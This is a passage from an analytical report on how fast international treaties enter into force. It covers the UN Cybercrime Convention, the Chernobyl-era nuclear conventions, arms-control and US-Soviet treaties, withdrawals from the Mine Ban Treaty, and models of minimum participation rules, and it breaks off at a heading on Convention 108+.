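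The treaty opened for signature ten months after its adoption, at a ceremony in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. The United Nations says 71 states and the European Union signed there, one of the largest turnouts of the past decade for a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General. Signatures continued through 2026, but ratifications stopped in April.

| Date | Signatories, including the EU | Ratifications |
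|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | 72 | 0 |
| 21 April 2026 | 76 | 3 |
| 16 July 2026 | 79 | 3 |
| 25 September 2026 | 95 | 3 |
| 4 December 2026 | 96 | 3 |

The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the dates of the individual signatures. The July figures match the depositary's count in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. The latest figures come from Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026), which refers to 96 countries, although one of the signatories is the EU.

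Thirteen states signed the convention between 22 and 25 September 2026, among them India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway. This was the same week as the burst of High Seas Treaty ratifications, which supports the idea that the General Assembly's calendar affects when states sign and ratify treaties. Governments also had a deadline, because the convention closes for signature on 31 December 2026 and states that have not signed by then can join only by accession.

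#### The first three ratifications

Qatar ratified the convention on 4 February 2026, a little over three months after signing. Azerbaijan and Viet Nam followed in mid-April, each just under six months after signing. All three rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also excluded the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images, citing Islamic law and its national legislation and values. Azerbaijan restricted some offences to cases of serious harm. Viet Nam declared that the convention's provisions would not apply directly in its domestic law.

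Reservations of this kind can speed up ratification, because a government can exclude the provisions it would find hard to carry out. They also mean that a count of ratifications overstates how much of the treaty countries have accepted.

Three ratifications is a low total even compared with environmental treaties. If the 71 states that signed in Hanoi had ratified at the pace of the environmental treaties in Mazzega's data, about nine would have done so by early December 2026. This estimate uses the lognormal curve described earlier and assumes that 86 per cent of signatories eventually ratify. The comparison is rough, since a cybercrime treaty may require more new criminal law than an environmental one.

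The organised crime convention is a closer match for the cybercrime convention because it had the same entry condition and 90-day wait. It took 2.8 years to enter into force. At that pace, the cybercrime convention would do so in August 2028, which would require 37 more ratifications by about mid-May of that year, or more than two a month. No state has ratified it in the past seven months. Russia, which proposed the treaty, had not completed ratification, and its government planned to submit the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations.

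#### Who has not signed, and why

The United States did not sign in Hanoi and still had not signed in December 2026. At the time of the ceremony, the State Department said only that it "continues to review the treaty". Japan, South Korea, New Zealand, Switzerland and nine of the 27 EU members, including Italy, were also missing from the Dutch register's list in late November.

Technology companies have warned that the convention could criminalize legitimate security research and expose them to legally difficult demands for data. Human rights groups object that it requires broad surveillance powers and lacks specific data protections, and that authoritarian governments could therefore use it to pursue critics abroad. Governments that stayed out may have had other reasons.

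Membership in the Budapest Convention, which covers many of the same issues, might make joining the UN convention less urgent, but it can't explain on its own why some countries haven't signed. The United States and Japan are members and haven't signed, but the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia are also members, and all three have signed.

Governments are also still arguing about how the convention will work. At a session in January 2026, they failed to agree on rules for the future conference of the parties, especially on the role of non-governmental groups (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). According to UNODC, the committee that drafted the convention has a mandate to negotiate a protocol that could add new crimes.

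China has proposed making it an offence to intentionally spread false information using AI. Russia has proposed a longer list that includes extremism, the criminal use of AI and a general clause for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before adding any offences. Anjum and Abdalla note that the convention's neutral wording can already cover crimes committed with AI.

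A meeting in January 2027 will consider the protocol. A cautious government might wait for the outcome before ratifying the original treaty, although a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. If many governments wait, negotiating additions so early could slow the treaty's ratification.

### The conventions that followed Chernobyl

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is at the other extreme. It entered into force on 27 October 1986, 31 days after it opened for signature. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had exploded on 26 April that year, and other countries learned of the accident only after monitors in Sweden detected radiation two days later. The convention required governments to report any accident that might spread significant radiation across a border, and to say when and where it had happened.

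Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna drafted the text that summer. Member states adopted it on 26 September together with a second convention, on assistance after a nuclear accident, and both opened for signature the same day.

The notification convention could enter into force within a month because it needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent by signature alone. The compulsory 30-day wait after the third consent took up nearly all of that month, so the third state must have consented within about a day of the convention's opening for signature.

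Larger countries took much longer. The Soviet Union ratified in December 1986, but the United States did not ratify until September 1988 and the United Kingdom until February 1990. The American and British lags, about two years and three and a half years, are ordinary in Mazzega's data, even though they followed the worst nuclear power accident in history.

The accident also prompted later treaties on safety and liability, which help to separate the possible causes of the speed.

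| Treaty | Opened | Consents needed | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification | September 1986 | 3 | 1 month |
| Assistance | September 1986 | 3 | 5 months |
| Joint protocol on liability | September 1988 | 10, five from each of two older conventions | 3.6 years |
| Nuclear safety | September 1994 | 22, including 17 with nuclear installations | 2.1 years |
| Supplementary compensation | September 1997 | 5, with a minimum total of nuclear capacity | 17.5 years |

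The low entry condition cannot be the whole explanation, because the convention on electronic communications also needed only three states and took seven years to enter into force. Without the accident, a notification treaty might have waited just as long for a third state to join.

Light obligations probably helped too. A duty to report accidents requires little of a government until it has one, and most governments expected to receive warnings rather than issue them. The assistance convention had the same origin, opening date and entry condition but took four months longer to enter into force. It does not require a country to send help, but it has more complicated clauses on costs, legal immunity and liability for damage. Four months is a small difference, though, and it depended on the decisions of only a few governments.

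The later treaties had heavier obligations and, in most cases, stricter conditions for entry into force. They also opened for signature years after the accident, when public attention had faded. Any of these factors could have slowed them down, and the dates alone don't show which mattered most.

Other disasters have not brought treaties into force nearly as quickly. The sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912 led to a convention on safety at sea in January 1914, but the First World War broke out and the convention never took effect. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled its oil off the English coast in 1967, governments adopted two conventions on oil pollution in November 1969, but both took more than five years to enter into force. Governments agreed on each text within three years of the disaster, which is fast for a treaty, but they did not ratify as quickly.

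The most plausible explanation for the 1986 record is that the accident led governments to agree on a text and made a few of them eager to act, and the entry rules allowed those few to bring it into force. If the convention had required 40 ratifications, its entry into force would have depended on governments that moved at their usual pace.

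## The record of arms-control treaties

The twelve multilateral arms-control treaties in the table below entered into force fairly quickly, even though they require governments to give up weapons or military options. The median time from opening for signature to entry into force was 1.7 years, compared with 2.85 years for the Council of Europe's 46 treaties. The fastest of the twelve took 66 days and the slowest just over four and a half years.

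| Treaty | Opened | In force | Time taken | Ratifications needed | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | August 1963 | October 1963 | 0.2 years | The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union | About 125 |
| Outer Space | January 1967 | October 1967 | 0.7 years | 5, including the same three | About 117 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1.7 years | The same three and 40 others | About 190 |
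| Biological Weapons | April 1972 | March 1975 | 3.0 years | 22, including the same three | About 189 |
| Environmental modification (ENMOD) | May 1977 | October 1978 | 1.4 years | 20 | About 78 |
| Moon Agreement | December 1979 | July 1984 | 4.6 years | 5 | 17 |
| Certain Conventional Weapons | April 1981 | December 1983 | 2.6 years | 20 | About 128 |
| Chemical Weapons | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4.3 years | 65 | 193 |
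| Anti-personnel mines | December 1997 | March 1999 | 1.2 years | 40 | 162 |
| Cluster munitions | December 2008 | August 2010 | 1.7 years | 30 | About 112 |
| Arms Trade | June 2013 | December 2014 | 1.6 years | 50 | 118 |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition | September 2017 | January 2021 | 3.3 years | 50 | 74 |

The mine ban count is from Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (December 2026). The United Nations' depositary record, *Arms Trade Treaty*, listed 118 parties to that treaty in April 2026. The nuclear prohibition treaty had 74 parties in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. Counts marked "about" are older and may be off by a few.

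ENMOD bans the use of weather and other natural processes as weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as booby traps and incendiary weapons through separate protocols, and governments have also used it for talks on autonomous weapons. The Moon Agreement bans weapons on the Moon and also calls for international rules on mining there.

Seven of the twelve treaties were in force within two and a quarter years, the AI Convention's current age, compared with only 28 per cent of the Council of Europe's treaties. Twelve cases give a very rough median. Even if they were a random sample of similar treaties, the true median could plausibly lie between 1.2 and 3.3 years, a range that includes the Council's median. The list also favours successes because it consists of well-known treaties. It omits the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature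 in 1996 and is still not in force, although adding it as an unfinished case would leave the median at 1.7 years.

### The Partial Test Ban

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. All three had ratified it by 10 October, when it entered into force.

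Of the treaties in the table that needed at least 20 ratifications, the mine ban entered into force fastest, in almost fifteen months. It is sometimes described as the fastest arms treaty ever to enter into force, a claim that Global Rift repeats from Canada's Library of Parliament, but the Partial Test Ban took about one-seventh as long.

Several things made the Partial Test Ban unusually easy to bring into force. It needed the consent of only the three governments that had written it, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had recently brought two of them close to nuclear war. Verification was a major sticking point in the talks, according to PNND, a network of legislators who support disarmament. Governments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from a distance but could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty avoided this problem by allowing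 underground tests, provided that their radioactive debris stayed within the country's borders.

The two months also exclude the work before signature. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* dates the first proposal for a test ban, made by India, to 1954. Counted from then, the treaty took nine years.

Three of the world's four nuclear powers were parties to the treaty from the day it took effect. The fourth, France, never joined and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974. China, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, also stayed out and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The three original parties moved their tests underground and continued them for more than 25 years.

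### Which capable states joined

The next table lists leading states with the capability relevant to each treaty, and the year each consented to be bound. For the nuclear treaties, these are states with nuclear weapons; for the Outer Space Treaty, states that can launch satellites; and for the Moon Agreement, states that have landed a spacecraft on the Moon. The relevant capability is harder to define for biological weapons and environmental modification, so those rows list major military powers.

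| Treaty | Capable states that joined | Capable states outside |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | United States, United Kingdom, Soviet Union, India (1963), Israel (1964), Pakistan (1988) | France, China, North Korea |
| Outer Space | United States, United Kingdom, Soviet Union, Japan (1967), France (1970), India (1982), China (1983) | Iran (signed only) |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation | United Kingdom (1968), United States, Soviet Union (1970), China, France (1992) | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
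| Biological Weapons | United States, United Kingdom, Soviet Union (1975), China, France (1984) | Israel |
| ENMOD | Soviet Union, United Kingdom (1978), United States (1980), China (2005) | France |
| Moon Agreement | None | United States, Russia, China, India, Japan |
| Certain Conventional Weapons | China, Soviet Union (1982), India (1984), France (1988), United States, United Kingdom (1995) | Iran, North Korea |
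| Chemical Weapons | India (1996), United States, China, Russia (1997), Libya (2004), Syria (2013) | Egypt, North Korea, Israel (signed only) |
| Anti-personnel mines | France, United Kingdom (1998), Türkiye, Belarus (2003), Ukraine (2005) | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan; five European states left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Cluster munitions | France, Germany, Japan (2009), United Kingdom (2010) | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel; Lithuania left in 2025 |
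| Arms Trade | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom (2014), South Korea (2016), China (2020) | Russia, India; the United States and Israel (signed only) |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition | None | All nine nuclear-armed states |

How quickly these treaties entered into force had little relation to how many countries joined them. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Moon Agreement were the slowest, taking 4.3 and 4.6 years to enter into force, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and the Moon Agreement has 17. The United States and Russia, which had the largest chemical stockpiles, both joined the chemical convention in 1997, and by 2023 its parties had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. None of the countries that have reached the Moon is a party to the Moon Agreement.

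Across all twelve treaties, the rank correlation between the time taken and the number of parties is about zero, so faster treaties did not tend to have more or fewer parties. Among the UN convention on organised crime and its three protocols, however, the faster treaties ended up with more parties. Those four treaties had the same entry condition and covered related subjects, while the arms treaties differ in both respects.

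#### Treaties made without the main holders

The mine, cluster munition and nuclear prohibition treaties all entered into force without the leading holders of the weapons they ban. For the mine ban, this was partly deliberate, because earlier UN talks on mines had required every government to agree, so the countries that relied most on mines could block a ban. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift describes a coalition of small and middle-sized powers that worked with campaigners and deliberately bypassed the UN's disarmament talks.

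That strategy helps explain both the treaty's speed and the gaps in its membership. Reluctant military powers could not delay the text, and the treaty could take effect without their ratification. Burkina Faso supplied the fortieth ratification on 16 September 1998 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Ottawa Convention Entry into Force*, 1999), and the treaty took effect the following March. It had more than 165 parties by 2024, but China, Russia and the United States remained outside (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026).

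The mine ban still led many countries to give up their mines. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles under it, more than 55 million mines in all, and for years even the major countries that had not joined largely avoided using mines. That restraint did not last everywhere, and Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reported extensive use in conflict by Myanmar and Russia, neither of which is a party to the treaty.

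No state that now has nuclear weapons has signed or joined the nuclear prohibition treaty. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counted 101 parties and signatories in November 2026, just over half of the world's states. They include South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before ratifying the treaty in 2019. Most of the 33 countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection are in Europe, where 33 of 47 states oppose the treaty.

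The Ban Monitor also compares the treaty's growth with that of older treaties. The treaty fell behind them about three and a half years after opening, then grew faster after the COVID-19 pandemic. Since then, it has broadly followed the path of the non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties at the same age, though with fewer parties. This comparison counts every party equally, but both older treaties already included the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union at that age.

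Even so, a capable state that stays out at first may join later. China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty 22 years after it took effect, and the United States took almost 14 years to join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Unlike the nuclear prohibition treaty, both already had other major powers as members.

### States that joined and then left

Until 2025, no state had left the Mine Ban Treaty. Then five left within eight weeks, the most to leave any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). A withdrawing state must give six months' notice. The Dutch government's treaty register lists the date of each notice and exit (Verdragenbank, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*).

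| State | Consented to be bound | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving. They had also joined late, between four and fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Poland had signed on 4 December 1997 but did not ratify for 15 years. These cases are weak evidence that slow ratification signals low commitment. All five countries border Russia, which would explain both their early hesitation and their departure, and five neighbours reacting to the same war are close to a single case.

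Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty from 17 July 2025. The treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal. The other parties rejected the move at their meeting in December 2025. Ukraine therefore still counts among the 162 parties, although it says it no longer applies the treaty.

The total has fallen only from 166 to 162 because Lebanon joined in May 2026. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined the year before. The net change of four parties understates what the treaty lost, because the Marshall Islands and Tonga have no mine industry, whereas Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines again.

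States have rarely withdrawn from other treaties in the group. Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention took effect in March 2025, and ReliefWeb called it unprecedented. Saudi Arabia left the Moon Agreement in January 2024. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, though other parties dispute whether it left legally, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

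The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and later announced that it did not intend to ratify it. Because the United States had never become a party, this was not a withdrawal. The ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* still lists the country as a signatory, with a note that it does not intend to ratify.

### What experts predicted for the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess whether weapons they export might be used in atrocities or other serious abuses. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to three. Journalists soon asked when it would take effect, and the experts' answers are a small test of their judgement.

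In Inter Press Service's *Arms Trade Treaty May Take Years to Be Legally Binding*, published nine days after the vote, Palitha Kohona said it was difficult to tell when the treaty would enter into force. Kohona was Sri Lanka's ambassador to the UN and had once headed the UN Treaty Section, which administers treaties deposited with the Secretary-General. He noted that China, Russia and India had serious reservations, and that the Comprehensive Test Ban had still not entered into force after 17 years. Katherine Prizeman, of the campaign group Global Action to Prevent War, thought the treaty would very likely be in force within five years. Widney Brown of Amnesty International considered American ratification unlikely.

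More predictions followed over the next 17 months. When the treaty opened for signature in June 2013, the campaign coalition Control Arms (2013) expected more than 100 signatures by the end of the year, and Westcott (2013) reported an expected wait of up to two years. A year later, Amnesty International predicted that further ratifications would soon bring the treaty into force (*Final push will bring landmark Arms Trade Treaty into force*, 2014). Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, did not expect the United States to ratify soon (Morley and Horner, *ATT Moves Closer to Entry Into Force*, 2014). Anna MacDonald of Control Arms saw no reason why every country that had voted for the treaty should not eventually ratify it (Inter Press Service, *Arms Trade Treaty Gains Momentum with 50th Ratification*, 2014).

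| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Kohona | Difficult to tell when it will enter into force | In force on 24 December 2014 |
| April 2013 | Prizeman | In force in under five years | In force after 1.7 years |
| April 2013 | Brown | American ratification unlikely | No ratification by April 2026 |
| June 2013 | Control Arms | Over 100 signatures by the end of 2013 | 115 |
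| June 2013 | Westcott | A wait of up to two years | 1.6 years |
| June 2014 | Amnesty International | In force in 2014 | Correct |
| June 2014 | Kane | No American ratification soon | No ratification by April 2026 |
| September 2014 | MacDonald | All 154 supporters should eventually ratify | 118 parties in April 2026, including China, which had abstained |

The forecasts of speed were accurate or too cautious, while the one broad forecast of uptake has so far proved too optimistic. Kohona declined to make a forecast, but his reasons for caution concerned countries whose ratification the treaty did not need. Russia and India have still not joined, and China did not join until 2020, but their absence did not delay the treaty's entry into force.

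Past treaties would have given a good estimate in this case. All ten earlier treaties in the first table had entered into force within five years, so Prizeman's forecast added little to the base rate. Their median time to entry into force was 1.7 years. For a treaty that opened on 3 June 2013, that gives early February 2015, about six weeks after the actual date.

That accuracy was partly luck. The same method, applied in September 2017, would have given a date of May 2019 for the nuclear prohibition treaty, 20 months before it entered into force. The sample also includes only predictions that journalists and campaigners happened to publish, and several came from people working to make them come true.

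Organised ceremonies helped speed up ratification of the Arms Trade Treaty. According to UN records, 34 of the first 53 ratifications came on three days. Eighteen states, all but one of them EU members at the time, ratified on 2 April 2014, the first anniversary of the treaty's adoption. Eight more ratified on the anniversary of its opening for signature, and another eight on 25 September 2014, during the General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. A forecaster who extended the trend from the weeks before any of these dates would have predicted much slower ratification.

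By July 2014, before the treaty took effect, 19 of its 118 signatories had declared that they would provisionally apply its main rules on arms transfers, according to the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2014). Countries joined more slowly after the first ratifications. The treaty gained 65 more parties between late September 2014 and April 2026, fewer than six a year, and 25 signatories had still not ratified it.

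### Treaties between Washington and Moscow

Treaties between two states are a separate class, because either state can stop the treaty by not ratifying it. The ten main nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or, later, Russia had very uneven results.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Time taken | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | May 1972 | October 1972 | 0.4 years | United States withdrew in 2002 |
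| SALT I interim agreement | May 1972 | October 1972 | 0.4 years | Expired in 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban | July 1974 | December 1990 | 16.4 years | New verification protocol agreed in 1990 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions | May 1976 | December 1990 | 14.5 years | New verification protocol agreed in 1990 |
| SALT II | June 1979 | Never | | United States did not ratify |
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) | December 1987 | June 1988 | 0.5 years | United States withdrew in 2019 |
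| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | 3.3 years | Expired in 2009 |
| START II | January 1993 | Never | | Russia abandoned it in 2002 |
| Moscow Treaty | May 2002 | June 2003 | 1.0 years | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | 0.8 years | Expired in February 2026 |

The eight treaties that entered into force took a median of 11 months. Counting the two that never did as the slowest raises the median to 2.2 years. Neither median describes a typical case, because five treaties took about a year or less and the other five took more than three years or never entered into force.

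Political events after signature account for much of the difference. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, which would have limited long-range missiles and bombers. START I, a treaty to cut such weapons, lost one of its two signatories when the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory and then had to agree on who would take over the treaty's obligations.

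START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, never took effect. The American Senate approved it in 1996, and Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 on the condition that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty remained in force. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

A treaty between two states needs both to ratify it, whereas a treaty open to nearly 200 states can usually reach its required number of ratifications even if one state loses interest, because another can take its place. But none of the eight bilateral treaties that entered into force had the problem of weapon holders staying out, since the only original members of each were the two countries with by far the largest nuclear arsenals.

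### Verified and unverified treaties

Inspections may slow a treaty's ratification, because governments must let foreign officials into sensitive sites and pass laws to allow it. They may also help ratification by reassuring legislators that the other side cannot cheat easily.

Three of the twelve multilateral treaties rely on international inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear prohibition treaty depend on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These three took a median of 3.3 years to enter into force, compared with 1.6 years for the other nine.

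A gap this large could easily arise by chance. Three treaties picked at random from the twelve would rank at least as slow as these three about 7 per cent of the time. The result also depends on how the nuclear prohibition treaty is classified, since it created no inspectorate of its own. Moving it to the unverified group raises the probability to 18 per cent.

Other differences could also explain the gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, more than any other treaty in the group, and its text ruled out entry into force during its first two years. The twelve treaties also aren't really independent cases, since the same three powers sponsored the four oldest, and many of the same governments and campaigners backed the bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

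Arms-control treaties with verification don't clearly attract more parties than those without it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but it has almost as many parties as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has them. The biological convention's weakness was compliance, as the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after ratifying it.

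In treaties between Washington and Moscow, strict verification does not seem to have slowed ratification and may have helped it. The INF treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, let each side inspect the other's bases and watch a missile factory around the clock, yet it entered into force in under six months. The Threshold Test Ban, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests, originally had no on-site inspections. The Senate did not approve it until 1990, after the two governments had agreed to let each other measure explosions at their test sites.

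## How entry conditions change the speed

Negotiators can make a treaty's entry into force depend on a few ratifications, on many, or on ratification by particular states, such as those with nuclear reactors. If governments ratify on the same dates regardless, a stricter condition can only delay entry into force. But the condition may also affect whether governments ratify at all, which is the main argument for a strict one.

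### Why negotiators choose different conditions

A low entry condition suits a treaty that is useful to its first few parties. Five countries that agree to share police evidence benefit even if nobody else joins. A high condition works better when the parties bear the costs but everyone benefits. A government that cuts pollution alone pays the full cost for a small share of the benefit, and it may lose industry to countries that do nothing. Where a few states have most of the weapons or produce most of the emissions, negotiators may name those states as required ratifiers or set a condition that is hard to meet without them.

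*Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo 2014), an undergraduate paper at Temple University, compares the entry conditions of 74 treaties in four fields. The paper rates a condition "high" if it requires ratification by particular states or a specified group, and "low" if it requires only a certain number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications, therefore had a low condition. All six trade treaties had high conditions, compared with only one of the 21 human rights treaties. High conditions were also more common in environmental and security treaties than in human rights treaties, and nearly all the security treaties with high conditions dealt with nuclear weapons.

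Diallo argues that negotiators set high conditions where they fear free riders, states that benefit from other countries' efforts without contributing. A government that mistreats its own citizens does little material harm to other states, so they can safely accept a human rights treaty before it does. Accepting a ban on nuclear tests before other states do is not safe in this way. The pattern fits this explanation, but the sample was small, and Diallo had to make a judgement call on three of the treaties.

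Governments also favour entry conditions that suit their own position. Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates to the UN climate talks about a future treaty. Small countries with little bargaining power tended to want a high minimum number of members, while industrialised countries preferred a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted a low emissions threshold, which would let the treaty take effect without them.

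### The theory of minimum participation

Economists call these clauses minimum participation rules, and they can overcome free riding. Suppose ten countries share a polluted sea. A country that cleans up its waste pays 4, and every country, including itself, gains 1. No country will do this voluntarily, because it would pay 4 to gain 1 whatever the others did. Yet if all ten cleaned up, each would pay 4 and gain 10, leaving it better off by 6.

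Now suppose the ten countries negotiate a treaty that takes effect only when all of them have ratified it. Any one country's refusal would stop the treaty, so each chooses between a net gain of 6 and nothing. Ratifying early is also safe, because a country isn't bound until all the others have ratified.

With a condition of five, the parties would gain only 1 each (5 minus 4), while the five countries outside would gain 5 each without paying anything. A condition of four or fewer would give the parties no reason to join. More generally, if joining costs *c* and each participant provides a benefit of *b* to every country, the required number *k* must satisfy

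$$k > \frac{c}{b}$$

Requiring more ratifications before a treaty enters into force brings larger gains if it does, but raises the risk that it never will. If each of the ten countries has an independent 95 per cent chance of being willing to ratify, there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten will be willing and a 99 per cent chance that at least eight will. A party's expected gain is therefore about 3.6 if ten ratifications are required and about 4 if eight are, so the lower requirement is better in this case.

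*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) examines why governments that want to free-ride would accept a minimum participation rule. In its model, countries first agree on the minimum number of participants, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. Some countries join and others stay out, and the minimum keeps the treaty stable. Even countries that do not intend to join may support the rule, because they benefit when more countries take part. In the example of the polluted sea, raising the condition from five countries to eight would raise an outsider's gain from 5 to 8.

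Laboratory experiments with similar games support part of the theory. Players cooperated reliably when the best outcome required everyone to take part. When it required only some players, they often blocked agreements that would have left the participants better off, possibly because they thought it unfair that others would benefit without taking part.

*Links Are Not Enough* (2026) models a package of 50 linked measures in a network of treaties. If the package takes effect only as a whole, the participants can pay for it themselves whenever it costs less than 92 per cent of its value. If it can take effect in parts, the gains that depend on each participant's own measures add up to only 14 per cent of that value. Partial entry into force works better where the benefits are local. For example, an OECD agreement on tax treaties changes the treaty between any two parties that both list it.

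Economists disagree about whether an entry condition still matters once states have signed. In Thoron's model (*Sign, then Ratify*, 2006), the condition can change the negotiations but has no effect on ratification, because a state is always better off refusing to sign than signing and then refusing to ratify. In practice, about 14 per cent of the signatures in Mazzega's environmental data seem not to have led to ratification. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) argues that minimum participation rules do help ratification, by addressing states' uncertainty about whether others will cooperate.

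Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that conditional promises change much in practice. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy, on the condition that other industrialised countries adopt it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto climate conference in 1997, European governments offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if the others did the same. The others again refused, and Europe settled for 8 per cent. A conditional promise protects the country that makes it, but it persuades others only if they value the joint result enough to contribute their share.

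### How long a low or high condition takes to meet

A condition's effect on timing is easier to estimate if we ignore its effect on governments' decisions. Suppose *N* states sign a treaty on the same day and each ratifies after its own independent delay. The treaty will then meet a condition of *k* ratifications at about the time a share *k*/*N* of the signatories has ratified.

The lognormal curve for Mazzega's data has a median of 2.66 years and a mean of 3.84, and those two figures determine its spread:

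$$\sigma=\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{3.84}{2.66}\right)}\approx 0.86$$

The time by which a share *p* of the signatories has ratified is then

$$t_p = 2.66 \times e^{0.86\,z_p}$$

where *z* is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it. For a treaty with 46 signatories, the number that have signed Convention 108+, the calculation for two possible conditions is as follows.

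| Condition | Share of signatories | *z* | Time to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ratifications | 10.9% | −1.23 | 0.9 years |
| 38 ratifications | 82.6% | 0.94 | 5.9 years |

The same governments, acting at the same pace, would take more than six times as long to reach 38 ratifications as to reach five. Chance alone would move both dates, but in four cases out of five the fifth ratification would come between 0.7 and 1.2 years after signature, and the 38th between 4.5 and 7.2 years after. The waiting period before entry into force would add to these times.

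The share of signatories that must ratify matters because a low share requires only the fastest governments, while a high share also requires some of the slowest. This helps explain why the number of ratifications alone was such a poor guide to speed among global treaties. The High Seas Treaty needed 60 ratifications, which was only 41 per cent of the 145 signatories it had by the time it took effect. The curve reaches 41 per cent at 2.2 years, and the treaty's sixtieth ratification came after two years.

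The curve is less accurate for the UN convention on organised crime. The convention needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, or 27 per cent of its eventual 147 signatories. On the curve, reaching that share takes 1.6 years, but the convention took about two and a half.

#### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that every signatory eventually ratifies, which matters mainly when the condition is high. If 14 per cent of the 46 never ratified, the fifth ratification would still come after about a year. The 38th would take about 12 years instead of six, because nearly all the states that would ever ratify would have to do so first. If each state independently had a 14 per cent chance of never ratifying, there would also be almost a one-in-five chance that the total never reached 38.

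The assumption that states' delays are independent can fail even when a treaty needs few ratifications to enter into force. Based on the curve, the Council of Europe's protocol on electronic evidence should have received its fifth ratification after about 0.9 years, but it still hadn't after four and a half years. By then, about 14 of the 22 states that signed on the first day should have ratified, even allowing for some that never would, but only two had. If the delays were independent, the chance of so few ratifying would be less than one in a million, so the delays almost certainly had some cause in common.

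States can also speed up entry into force by ratifying together, as they did at the ceremonies for the Arms Trade Treaty. This helps a treaty meet a high entry condition sooner than the curve suggests.

Signatories rarely all sign on the same day, and a forecaster does not know at the start how many there will be. If the curve starts on the date the treaty opens for signature, late signatures make it too optimistic. Accessions make it too pessimistic, because they count towards most global treaties' entry conditions but are not included in the signatures. The delays come from environmental treaties, and treaties on other subjects may require more or less domestic legislation.

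### Convention 108+

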